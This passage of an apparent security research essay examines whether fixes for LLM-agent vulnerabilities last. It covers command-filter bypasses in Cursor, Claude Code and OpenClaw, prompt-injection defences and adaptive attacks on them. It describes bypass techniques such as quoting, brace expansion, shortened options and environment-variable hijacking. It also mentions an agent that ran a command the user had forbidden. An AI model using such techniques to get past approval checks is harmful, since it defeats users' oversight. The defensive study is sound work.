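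The next advisory, on 9 July 2026, concerned the permissive mode. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54769* (2026) rates the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity. With full_eval turned on, Langroid emptied one of the two sets of names an expression can use, to limit what the expression could do. But Python automatically adds its built-in functions to the other set, including one that loads libraries, so an attacker who could influence the prompt could run any code. Version 0.65.2 removed access to those functions. In Garware's tests, the violation occurred in 0.65.1 but not in 0.65.2.

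This attack doesn't show that the earlier fixes failed, because they covered only the default mode, and Langroid had told developers that the other mode offered no protection. One could still call it a second bypass, since the component and the harm were the same, and an operator whose server had been taken over would not care which setting the attacker had used.

Alternatively, this may simply have been a new flaw. MITRE's account partly supports this view, since it describes a failed attempt at isolation. If the developers meant the permissive mode to have some limits, those limits had their own bug. But the documentation did not include advice to rely on them.

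Garware treats the case as a change of standard. The same probe also succeeded in versions 0.59.31 and 0.59.32 with full_eval turned on, but Garware does not count these results as incomplete fixes. On this view, behaviour that Langroid had documented became a vulnerability with the July advisory. This seems the best reading for judging the earlier patches, because a patch should be held to the invariant that its developers set out to restore. Version 0.65.2 then has to meet the stricter standard, and the durability of that fix should be measured from its release.

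When there are few fixes to count, this choice can change the bypass rate a lot. Langroid released two fixes for the default mode, in 0.53.15 and 0.59.32. One of them failed if only the February report counts as a bypass, and both failed if the July report counts too. A reported bypass rate should therefore come with an explanation of how such cases were counted.

The new standard was still probably an improvement. Langroid's condition for using full_eval is difficult to meet because "all input" includes the table as well as the user's question. A trusted employee who opens a spreadsheet from a stranger is giving the model untrusted input. A developer could easily take "trusted" to mean only the application's users.

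### Measuring how long fixes last

The most obvious measure of durability is the share of fixes that someone has bypassed, where a bypass should count only if it violates the same invariant the fix was meant to protect. Follow-up patches are a poor substitute for bypasses because developers also issue them for other reasons. Qi and colleagues examined 1,646 vulnerabilities in open-source software of all kinds that had more than one recorded patch. In 830 of them, developers had patched different branches or related projects, often because they maintained several versions at once. The study classified 641 as having incomplete fixes and 119 as having fixes that introduced bugs, and some vulnerabilities fell into more than one category.

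Another measure is the time to bypass, which should run from a fix's release to the first demonstration that it fails. Measuring from when a developer first writes the patch can be misleading. Among the 518 incomplete fixes for which Qi and colleagues report an interval, 336 had their first and last patches less than a day apart, so many of those first patches probably never reached users on their own.

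Public dates are often a rough guide to how long a fix lasted. The advisory for PraisonAI's recipe path appeared on 8 May 2026, 24 days after the one for the original flaw. GitLab dates the notice of the next missed path 29 May, but OSV dates the CVE record 21 July. The interval between the second and third disclosures is therefore 21 or 74 days, depending on the database, and both figures count from the 8 May advisory rather than from the release of the fix.

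Times to bypass also leave out every fix that nobody has bypassed. PraisonAI's 24 days and Langroid's 260 days show how quickly two failures came to light, but we can't use them to estimate how long a typical fix lasts.

Including the unbroken fixes creates a different problem, because researchers will have observed some for years and others for only a few weeks. A survival curve handles this by estimating the share of fixes still unbroken at each point after release, counting each fix only for as long as someone observed it. Medical researchers use the same method when patients leave a trial before it ends.

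Here is an invented example with five fixes. Researchers bypass one at month 2 and another at month 6. The other three are unbroken when last observed, at months 3, 8 and 12. The simple share is two out of five, or 40%. The survival estimate changes only when a bypass occurs:

| Month | Event | Fixes under observation just before | Estimated share unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bypass | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
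| 3 | Observation of one fix ends | 4 | 80% |
| 6 | Bypass | 3 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 8 | Observation of one fix ends | 2 | 53% |
| 12 | Observation of the last fix ends | 1 | 53% |

If researchers bypass *d* of the *n* fixes still under observation at some point, the survival estimate is multiplied by (1 − *d*/*n*). By month 6, the estimated share bypassed is 47%. This is higher than the simple share of 40% because the simple share counts the fix last seen at month 3 as a success, although nobody knows what happened to it afterwards. The survival estimate assumes that it then faced the same risk as the fixes still under observation.

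That assumption can be wrong. If researchers stop watching the fixes that look most solid, the remaining ones will be weaker than average and the curve will understate how durable fixes are. Estimates from small samples are also very imprecise. With only five fixes, the standard error of the 47% is about 25 percentage points, so the difference from 40% only illustrates the method.

### Why an untested fix can look durable

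A survival curve for software fixes also differs from one for patients because it often records when someone discovered a failure, not when the failure began. PraisonAI's recipe path was open on the day the developers released their fix, and the later advisory only made this public. Most bypasses by changed input or a sibling path are likewise possible from the day of the fix, so the time to bypass is the time to discovery, which depends on how hard people looked. Only a regression involves a fix that worked and then stopped working.

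A defective fix can have no recorded failures if nobody tests it. In the Linux study, most of the defective fixes were discovered within 50 to 200 days, but a mistake in one went unnoticed for 1,564 days. Liu and colleagues searched the kernel for code similar to what developers had already patched, and found two more incomplete fixes that would have counted as successes until then because nobody had reported them.

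*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) describes a more recent example from InLong, a platform for moving data. Researchers were testing whether language models could repair an access-control flaw disclosed in 2023. Some of the models' patches also protected a second way to delete data, which the official fix had left open. The researchers confirmed that an attack on this path worked. The gap, which they found partly by accident, had lasted about three years when an official patch for it came out on 22 June 2026.

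Observing a fix for longer doesn't solve this problem if nobody is trying to break it. Suppose two fixes are both unbroken after a year, but several researchers with full access to the source code spent a month trying to get past one, while nobody examined the other. Both look the same on a survival curve. The comparison can even favour the weaker fix, since popular projects are tested more and so more of their failures are found. Qi and colleagues make a similar point about programming languages. Widely used languages have more tools for finding incomplete fixes, so such fixes may be just as common in other languages but harder to see.

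A claim that a fix has lasted should state how people tested it as well as how much time has passed. Useful details include which paths the testers tried, how many attempts they made, whether they had read the patch, and which version and settings they used. Stone found that researchers who report a bug often don't go back to study the patch, even though they may be best placed to find what it missed.

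## Sanitising inputs and model outputs

Sanitisation means inspecting, rewriting or rejecting text according to its content before another component uses it. LlamaIndex's patch did this, as does Langroid's filter for table expressions. Sanitisation is a tempting response to a vulnerability report because a few lines of code can block the original trigger without removing the feature.

An application can sanitise text at two points. An input check examines a question, email or web page before the model reads it. An output check examines the model's code, query or command before it reaches the sink.

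Checking inputs is harder than checking outputs. An attacker can phrase a request to delete files in countless ways, in any language the model understands, and the model may turn all of them into the same command. An output check can at least examine the exact text that the sink will receive. Wang and colleagues warn that developers may rely too heavily on input filtering because they overestimate how well it works. Some input checks instead use a second model to detect attacks, which has its own weaknesses.

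### Forms of sanitisation

The simplest form is a denylist, a list of forbidden patterns. If the text matches any of them, the software rejects it or asks the user for approval, and it lets everything else through. An allowlist lets through only text that matches a permitted pattern. Langroid's filter is an allowlist that permits only approved table operations. An allowlist stops inputs the developer never thought of, which a denylist would let through, but some of the inputs it stops are harmless.

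Developers can combine the two. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran certain read-only commands without asking the user but used a denylist to block their dangerous options (RyotaK, 2026, *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways*). For example, it allowed the command that displays manual pages but tried to block options that make this command start another program.

Escaping rewrites characters that have a special meaning so that the sink treats them as ordinary text. On a web page, a less-than sign opens an HTML tag, so the application replaces it with a code that the browser displays as a less-than sign. LoLLMs-WebUI, another chat interface, did not do this adequately, so a script in the model's output could run in the user's browser, as Wang and colleagues describe. Escaping makes all of the text inert, so nobody has to decide which parts are harmful. But the method must suit where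 the text will appear, because the rules inside a link or a script differ from those inside a paragraph.

Normalising converts different ways of writing the same thing into one standard form before a check. For instance, a file path can contain encoded characters, steps up to a parent folder, or a symbolic link (a file that points to another location). According to Wang and colleagues, a robust fix resolves the path to its standard form, checks it against a list of permitted folders, and avoids letting user input decide critical paths.

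The order in which code checks a file path and resolves its symbolic links is important. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) found that some of OpenClaw's code checked whether a path was inside the permitted folder before resolving symbolic links, so a link inside the folder could lead outside it.

### Two patches that left a way through

LlamaIndex's table component passed code written by the model to exec, a Python function that runs whatever code it receives. The patch for this flaw, CVE-2023-39662, included a rule against underscores. The rule made some sense because Python uses underscores in the names of many internal attributes, and attackers often use those attributes to get from a harmless object to a powerful function.

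Wang and colleagues describe a bypass, CVE-2024-3271, that used code without underscores. The developers had blocked underscores, which the reported attack used, but left exec in place, so it still ran any code that passed the check.

The other patch fixed an ordinary software flaw, one that did not need a model, in MLflow, a platform for managing machine-learning experiments and models. MLflow lets users delete files that an experiment produced, but it must never delete anything outside the designated folder. A function checked each path for "..", which refers to the parent folder. In CVE-2023-6831, an attacker could get past the check by writing the dots in the percent-encoding used in web addresses.

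MLflow's developers then patched the function, but the new version decoded some paths twice and mishandled characters such as tabs and newlines. An attacker could use these mistakes to disguise the dots again and delete critical files on the server (CVE-2024-1560). The patch normalised the path, but the path still changed after the check. A normalised path is safe only if the application checks its final form and passes exactly that form to the file system.

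Paths seem to be particularly difficult to sanitise. Path flaws account for 11 of the 24 ineffective fixes in Wang and colleagues' survey (46%), but only 130 of the 529 vulnerabilities (25%). Injection flaws account for 6 of the ineffective fixes and 133 of the vulnerabilities, or 25% of each. The number of ineffective fixes is small, and the paper does not give the number of fixes for each type of flaw, so the difference could be partly due to developers fixing path flaws more often.

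### The argument that filters fail

The general case against sanitisation has four premises:

1. A filter judges a text by its surface, meaning the characters it contains.
2. The sink interprets the same text by its own rules.
3. The filter and the sink disagree about some inputs.
4. Attackers can find those inputs.

If all four are true, adding more patterns to the filter makes a bypass harder to find but does not rule one out. Finisky's *How Claude Code Defends Against Bash Injection*, a post on a personal blog, explains how this applies to Bash, a program that runs typed commands. Bash removes quotation marks from a command before running it, so a filter has to remove them too. The code that does this is a small parser, and any difference between its rules and Bash's gives an attacker a possible way past the filter.

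Most filters judge text by its surface form, but some of the more successful ones parse a command into its parts and examine its structure.

Each sink processes text by its own rules, and the result can also depend on things outside the text. For example, the same command to list a project's branches may start a different program if someone changed a setting earlier. A filter that checked each command separately would miss this, even if it parsed every command perfectly.

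Attackers can usually find a disagreement if one exists. The rules of shells and programming languages are public, as is the filter in an open-source project, so an attacker can test guesses privately as often as necessary. Sometimes a disagreement turns up without anyone searching for it. *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a post on the user forum for the code editor Cursor, describes an agent that ran npm, a tool for managing JavaScript packages, after the user had forbidden it. The agent used a command that set a variable before starting npm. The post mentions no attacker, and the agent seems to have been carrying out its task.

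The weakest premise is that the filter and the sink will inevitably interpret input differently. Suppose a tool looks up orders by number. Its filter converts the user's text to a whole number, rejects anything that won't convert, and passes the number to the database. The database never interprets the original text, so its interpretation can't differ from the filter's.

OpenClaw adopted a check of this kind for Telegram messages. It used to compare the sender's username with a list of permitted users, but a stranger can claim a username that its owner has given up. After the fix, it compared only the permanent number that Telegram assigns to each account. Two numbers either match or don't, and a sender cannot choose a new one. Suwansathit and colleagues note that one of the project's own tests had confirmed that matching by username worked. The developers rewrote the test to require that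 matching by username fail.

A filter can fail even on a small language if it parses input differently from the sink. Internet addresses are short strings, but OpenClaw's guard against requests to internal addresses missed some IPv4 addresses written in IPv6 notation. If the language is large, a filter can fail even when it shares the sink's parser. For example, a filter can use Python's own parser to determine the structure of a piece of code, but not everything the code will do when it runs.

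Sanitisation can therefore last where the sink accepts only a small language and the filter uses the same parser as the sink. Preferably, the filter also passes on the parsed value instead of the original text. A small language and a shared parser are uncommon in LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities. In 27 of the 41 that Ma and colleagues catalogued, the application runs code or a database query that the model wrote, so the sink accepts a large language.

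### Command approval in OpenClaw

Agents constantly run commands in the shell, which is another large language. OpenClaw can run commands on its user's machine, so it has to check which ones need approval. Suwansathit and colleagues classified 470 security advisories filed against the project between 31 January and 15 April 2026, and 77 (16.4%) concerned the component that approves commands. Only the gateway that connects OpenClaw's parts (121) and the connections to messaging services (119) had more.

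The study attributes the concentration of flaws in command approval to one assumption, that software can identify a command from its text. It shows how this assumption failed in three bypasses that the developers patched between 22 and 24 February:

- **Joined lines.** In a shell, a backslash at the end of a line joins that line to the next. OpenClaw's parser treated the combination as an ordinary character, so it failed to notice a nested command that appeared only after the shell had joined the lines.
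- **Programs that contain other programs.** BusyBox packs many standard commands, including a shell, into one program. If a user permanently approved a shell command that ran through BusyBox, OpenClaw recorded approval for BusyBox itself. Any later command could then run through its shell without approval.
- **Shortened options.** Many programs accept an abbreviated option name. OpenClaw blocked an option that makes the sorting command start another program, but only when the model wrote the option's name in full.

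The three flaws were reported and fixed separately. Nobody could have found the second by making small changes to the first, because they depend on different programs with different rules. Fixing one mismatch therefore need not reveal the next. The study does not report how many of the other 74 advisories have the same cause, and the total number of advisories partly reflects how much attention OpenClaw attracted.

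Developers also repeat mistakes that others have already described. About six weeks before OpenClaw's patches, RyotaK published a bypass of Claude Code that exploited the same mistake, using a shortened option of a different command, the version-control program Git.

OpenClaw's new code expands a shortened option before checking it and rejects any option that it doesn't recognise or that could have several meanings. For BusyBox, the developers wrote a module that identifies the command inside and doesn't record a permanent approval when it can't identify the command safely. Both fixes should be more durable than only adding the reported text to a denylist, since an unfamiliar input now leads to a refusal.

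Suwansathit and colleagues also suggest running approved commands directly, without a shell. The application would pass the program's name and its arguments separately, so no shell would join lines or expand nested commands. This would eliminate the first bypass, but not those that depend on how a program interprets its arguments. BusyBox would still choose a program from its first argument, and the sorting command would still accept shortened options.

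Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) describes how harmful arguments to pre-approved commands let attackers run code through three popular agents, which it does not name. It recommends a sandbox and argument separation, which prevents a program from mistaking supplied text for an option.

### A survey of eleven agents

*GuardFall*, a survey that the security company Adversa AI published on 30 June 2026, covered eleven open-source agents that run shell commands. Ten of them failed, but only five of those ten had a filter to bypass. The other five either had no filter or relied on a container, an isolated environment that the operator can switch off.

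For each agent with a filter, the researchers copied the matching code from the project and tested it with five techniques:

- placing quotation marks inside a command's name, which the shell removes
- using a variable that the shell replaces with a space
- making the shell compute the command's name from a nested command
- encoding a command, then decoding it and passing it to a shell
- using an ordinary program that can delete or overwrite files when given certain options

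The first four work because the filter and the shell parse the text differently. The last works even when both parse it the same way, because the filter has no rule for what the option does.

| Protection | Agents | Test cases that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the raw text | Hermes, opencode, Goose | opencode 16 of 16, Goose 22 of 23, Hermes failed on all five techniques |
| Filter that first splits the command into words | Cline (optional filter), Roo-Code | Cline 2 of 13, Roo-Code 4 of 18 |
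| No filter | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | Not applicable |
| Container that the operator can switch off | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Not applicable |
| Filter that follows more of the shell's rules | Continue | 0 of 21 |

The number of cases varies because some techniques did not apply to every filter. The researchers ran the same 13 cases against Cline in two configurations. Eight got through when Cline used only a denylist, and two did when it also used an allowlist. This is a small test of one product, but it separates the effect of the list from the effect of the parser.

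Adversa AI also ran the complete agents with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to see whether an attack could begin with a malicious file or tool result. The model refused a direct request to run a destructive command, but often produced the command when it appeared to be a routine part of building a project. The attacks also required that the agent could run commands without human approval, or that an operator had switched off the container. The survey therefore does not show that someone using these agents with every safeguard turned on would have lost files.

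Continue, a coding assistant, did best. Its filter has five steps:

1. It splits the command into words as the shell would, removing quotation marks.
2. If a word contains a variable, it asks the user for approval.
3. If it finds a nested command, it checks that command too, and treats the whole at least as strictly as the nested part.
4. If the command sends its output to an interpreter such as Bash or Python, it asks for approval.
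5. It blocks commands on a list of destructive patterns, whatever the user's settings.

In two of these steps, Continue avoids a mismatch by prompting the user instead of predicting what the command will do. It does not predict the value of a variable or read the text being passed to an interpreter.

The filter also requests approval for many harmless commands, because they often contain variables such as the one for the user's home folder. Adversa AI observes that such interruptions lead developers to turn on automatic modes. In Continue's command-line version, the automatic mode ignores the filter's requests for approval. The researchers tried 24 harmful commands, and none ran in the default mode without approval. In automatic mode, the filter blocked six, and the other 18 ran or would have run. In the default mode, only a user refusing the request would have stopped those 18.

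Adversa AI calls Continue's design the only sound defence for an agent that works directly on a developer's computer. This claim is too strong, because Adversa AI acknowledges two gaps in the same report: nested commands inside a quoted argument, and destructive options missing from the list. The 21 cases also used techniques the researchers already knew, so the score of zero is weak evidence of how the design would handle new ones.

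### From forbidden commands to permitted ones

Cursor and Claude Code both replaced a denylist with an allowlist in 2025. The change fits the Cline comparison, and RyotaK recommends it to other developers, but neither allowlist was completely effective.

Cursor had let its agent run commands automatically unless they appeared on the user's denylist. *The Denylist Delusion* (Naamneh and Gold, 2025) describes four ways around this list. An agent could encode a command, put it in a nested shell, write it into a script and run the script, or place quotation marks inside the command's name. Cursor at first replied that users should have written more thorough lists, for example by also forbidding shells.

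Naamneh and Gold answered that no list could be complete. Because the shell removes the extra quotation marks, every forbidden command has infinitely many spellings that do the same thing. This objection is decisive against comparing raw text with a finite list of commands, but weaker against a filter that removes quotation marks before checking, as Continue's does. Such a filter would still not stop an agent from writing a forbidden command into a script.

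Cursor told the researchers that it would retire the denylist in version 1.3, and Backslash Security, which published their work, later confirmed the removal. In the meantime, Naamneh and Gold advised users to switch to the allowlist, though they did not consider it sufficient. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-54131*, the allowlist also had a flaw, fixed in version 1.3, that let an attacker hide a forbidden command inside a permitted one by using the shell's notation for nested commands.

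The fix did not last. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) describes another nested command that ran without approval in versions from 1.3.4 until 2.0. This one used brace expansion, a shorthand that the shell turns into several words. HiddenLayer reported it on 29 July 2025, eight days after Naamneh and Gold's article, and confirmed the fix 99 days later. Brace expansion failed against the open-source agents in Adversa AI's survey, so a technique that fails against one parser may still work against another.

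A third flaw let attackers run their own program without disguising anything as a permitted command. Lisichkin (2026), in *The Agent Security Paradox*, found that Cursor ran certain commands built into the shell without asking for approval, even if the user's allowlist was empty. Some of these commands set environment variables, which other programs read for their settings. An injected prompt could make the agent change the variable that determines which program Git uses to display its output. The next time the agent ran an ordinary Git command, Git would start the attacker's program. The user might have approved that Git command, or put Git on the allowlist long before.

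In this attack, the text of the Git command is undisguised, but an earlier command has changed its effect. Lisichkin reported the flaw in August 2025. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) lists version 2.3 as the fix. Cursor now asks for approval of any command that its parser can't classify, which brings its default closer to that of a true allowlist.

Before version 1.0.4, Claude Code's allowlist included commands that could read a file and send its contents over the network without the user's confirmation, according to Vulners' *CVE-2025-55284*. An allowlist can fail this way even when the parser works correctly, if it permits a command that can do too much.

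The denylist of options was the next weak point. Four of RyotaK's eight bypasses used a harmful feature that the denylist had missed, such as an option or a built-in instruction that runs another program. The other four exploited differences between how Claude Code interpreted a command and how the command actually ran. In one, Claude Code's pattern assumed that every option of a command was followed by a value. One option takes no value, so the program ran the next word as a command, while Claude Code treated it as harmless data. A better parser would have stopped these last four bypasses, but not necessarily the first four.

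Anthropic replaced the denylist of options with an allowlist in version 1.0.93. *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, notes that a reliable attack required a way to put untrusted text into the model's context. These bypasses are therefore a risk mainly through prompt injection.

A later bypass affected the same check. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64755* (2025) describes an error in how Claude Code parsed commands for sed, a text-editing program, which allowed an attacker to write to any file on the machine. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.31. In *An Evening with Claude (Code)*, Chester (2025) reports finding the flaw in one evening. One of RyotaK's eight bypasses had also used sed. It is unclear from the public entries whether the new allowlist introduced the error or older code containing it survived the change. Either way, the allowlist did not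 ensure that only read-only commands ran without approval.

The order of publication is misleading here. INCIBE published its entry for the sed flaw on 21 November 2025 and its entry for RyotaK's bypasses on 3 December, although Anthropic had fixed the bypasses in an earlier version. A reader who went by these dates would conclude that the allowlist came after the sed flaw and solved it.

Claude Code also lets users write rules that forbid commands. Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* reports that Claude Code stopped checking these rules when a command had more than 50 parts. It asked the user for approval instead, without mentioning that it had skipped the rules. According to a comment in the code, legitimate commands are never that long. This is probably true of commands that people type, but a malicious project file can tell an agent to write a longer one. Finisky describes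 a newer parser that accepts only the command structures it recognises, but according to Adversa AI, every public version of Claude Code still used the older one, which relies on patterns.

Cursor has since changed what it promises about the allowlist. It told HiddenLayer that the allowlist was "best-effort, not a security boundary" and recommended its sandbox, which was then available only on macOS. Its newer guidelines discourage users from relying on allowlists at all. As with Langroid's full_eval setting, these statements affect whether a later bypass counts as a failed fix.

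Lisichkin would go further and abandon allowlists, letting agents run any command inside an isolated environment. Adversa AI replies that isolation protects only what is outside the container, and that a coding agent often works on the real project with the developer's real credentials. Operators also switch containers off, and when the researchers did this with OpenHands and SWE-agent, both agents ran the destructive command on the host machine.

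## Retrained models, prompt rules and attack detectors as fixes

A command filter checks what the model has already written, but developers can also try to stop the model from following an attacker's instructions. Suppose a researcher reports that an email assistant forwards private messages when an incoming email contains a hidden instruction. The developer can add a rule to the system prompt, the model's vendor can train the model to resist such instructions, or either can add a classifier that screens incoming text for attacks.

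Retrained models, prompt rules and attack detectors all make the attack less likely to work, but none guarantees that the assistant sends private messages only to people the user chose. Calling the flaw "fixed" therefore means only that attacks succeed less often. Their success rate still depends on who is attacking and how many attempts they get.

### How developers build them

A prompt rule is the quickest response to a reported attack. The developer adds an instruction to the system message, such as one telling the assistant to ignore requests inside emails, and replays the attack several times. Some developers also use spotlighting, which separates trusted from untrusted text with markers, or prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

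A prompt rule is only more text in the same context, so the model may follow the attacker's text instead. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes early developers who added an instruction to disable browsing, which attackers overrode with an instruction to enable it. A rule may also stop working when the developer upgrades the model. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* recommends prompt patterns to account for differences between that model and its predecessor, including in how it handles text that users paste into their messages.

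Adversarial training changes the model itself. It usually has four steps:

1. Collect attacks that work, from vulnerability reports, live products, human testers or other models.
2. Place each attack in material an agent would read, such as an email, and give the agent an ordinary task that requires that material.
3. Score what the agent does.
4. Adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, mixing in tasks without attacks.

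*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the scoring rule U × (1 − A), where U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the inbox, and an email in it tells the agent to forward the messages. An agent that summarises the inbox and forwards nothing scores 1. An agent that forwards the messages scores 0, and so does one that stops work at the first suspicious email. Another method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to copy the actions it took when the same material contained no attack.

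A developer who rents a model from a vendor usually can't retrain it, and has to report the attack and wait for a new version. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI paper *GPT-Red*, warn that collections of reported attacks are small, so models trained only on them quickly overfit to their patterns and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

A detector is a separate model, often a small one, that scores text for signs of an attack. After someone reports an attack, the developer can train the detector on it and some variations, and set a threshold score above which the application discards the text. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also discards more harmless text. The reported attack counts as fixed once it scores above the threshold, but an attacker may be able to disguise it, as with the encrypted instructions that detectors missed in Grok.

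Other detectors rely on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call, the instruction to make it probably came from the tool results and not from the user.

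### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
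| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A fix that cuts an attack's success rate from 1% to 0.1% is a large improvement, but an attacker can cancel it by trying ten times as often. An attacker can also make many attempts at once. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of one email reaching a thousand inboxes. If the assistant reading each inbox had an independent 0.1% chance of obeying the email, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did.

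Real attempts are not independent, however. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards. The formula gives an 86% chance of at least one success after ten attempts, but the measured figure was only 78.6% after 200.

One likely reason is that success rates differ between tasks, and repeating an attack does little in tasks where the model reliably resists it. Suppose an attack never succeeds in half of the tasks and succeeds 2% of the time in the other half. The average success rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts at each task, the attacker will have succeeded in about 43% of them, compared with 63% if the rate were 1% in every task.

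An attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next. Wallace and colleagues gave an attacking model the same number of queries in two conditions. In one it made independent attempts, and in the other it saw the target's responses and revised its attack. The revised attacks succeeded more often, especially when the attacking model was allowed many queries.

Monitoring can reduce *k*. If an operator detects each failed attempt with probability *q* and then blocks the attacker for good, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is *p*/(*p* + *q* − *pq*). When *p* is 1% and *q* is 20%, that chance is about 4.8%, however many attempts the attacker had planned. Without monitoring, an attacker who can keep trying would almost certainly succeed eventually. Poireault reports that Fogel wants monitoring and automatic containment to run as fast as the agents, because an attack can unfold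 within minutes.

This calculation assumes that the attacker practises on the monitored system and cannot return under another name. But an attacker can often practise elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues gave their automated attacker, GPT-Red, a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red tested many messages on the simulation before attacking the real machine, where it posed as an administrator and got the price of an expensive item cut to $0.50. Monitoring the real machine would not have revealed the practice attempts.

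### Tests by attackers who adapt

Many evaluations of defences are static, meaning that they replay a fixed list of attacks. An adaptive attacker instead designs attacks around the defence and revises them after each result. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences this way. For each defence, they chose whichever of their methods seemed most likely to work:

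- using the model's internal calculations to adjust the attack text
- training an attacking model by rewarding its successes
- having a model repeatedly rewrite the most promising attacks
- running a competition with more than 500 human participants

Most of the defences had reported success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The automated attacks did far better:

| Type | Defence | Adaptive attack success |
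|---|---|---|
| Prompt rules | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Prompt rules | RPO | 96 to 98% |
| Adversarial training | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Adversarial training | StruQ, Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Detectors | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret tests | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |
| Secret tests | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

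RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks, and the other ten defenses target prompt injection or both. Results from a fixed set of attacks could be very misleading. Such attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign 2% of the time, and against the two prompt techniques as little as 1% of the time.

The successful attacks help explain why the defences failed. One attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request did not help, because the agent was still trying to fulfil it. An attack on the Protect AI detector resembled an ordinary note about company policy. A detector strict enough to flag it would also flag many harmless notes.

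These percentages don't measure the chance that a single malicious email works. The attackers had many attempts and a lot of computing power, and the automated attacks on detectors also used the detector's confidence score, which an outsider may not have. The defences also faced different benchmarks, so the table doesn't rank them. It does show that a low score on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker.

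On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in detectors, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

Later papers report similar results. *AutoPI* (2026) cites a study in which attackers with access to the model's internals succeeded more than 50% of the time against all eight agent defences tested. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) explains that even an adaptive test can be falsely reassuring, because an attacking model that fails every time gets no signal to learn from and never improves. The researchers solved this by training the attacker against a series of increasingly robust models, and found that leading models and defences were still vulnerable.

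### Why a larger collection of attacks can give a weaker defence

In November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether a model becomes safer with every attack added to its training. They used two existing tools that generate prompt injections, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded in 68.75% of the training tasks and collected 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and collected 4,282.

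The researchers trained separate copies of two models on each collection, using both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They then tested the copies with three attacks that were not in the training data. They also built a third tool, PIPETTE-Red, which rewards variety. These are the success rates of whichever attack worked best:

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
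|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection produced the more vulnerable agent in three of the four comparisons between the first two tools. But the test had only 40 tasks, so the first comparison is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and the other three differ by one or two. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose tasks where simple attacks had already worked on an unprotected model. The rates therefore apply to tasks already known to be vulnerable, not to everyday use.

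The comparison is also between two trained agents, so it does not show that training made an agent easier to hijack than it would have been without training. A large collection of attacks is also not harmful in itself, since PIPETTE-Red collected the most attacks and gave the lowest rate in every row.

He and colleagues attribute the difference at least partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, it can earn more reward by reusing the trick on other tasks. Both tools have measures to encourage variety, but these respond to wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its own by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

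PIPETTE-Red instead uses a language model to describe how each successful attack redirects the agent, and condenses the descriptions into a list of strategies. A successful attack earns an extra reward of 1 − *E*, where *E* is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the known strategies explain it. A reworded version of an old attack therefore earns almost no extra reward.

To check for repetition, the researchers measured how well the strategies in each collection explained a separate set of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, while PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60. The scores are rough because a language model did the grading, but they fit the explanation. Similarly, adding a hundred rewordings of one reported email to the training data may teach a model little about the next attack.

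### The developers' case for training

Wallace and colleagues make the strongest case for this approach. They agree that a fixed collection of attacks is inadequate, so OpenAI trains an attacking model, GPT-Red, together with the defending model. GPT-Red may change only material that a real attacker could plausibly control, such as one search result. It tests draft attacks on the defender and earns a reward if its final attack works. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. As the defender improves, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

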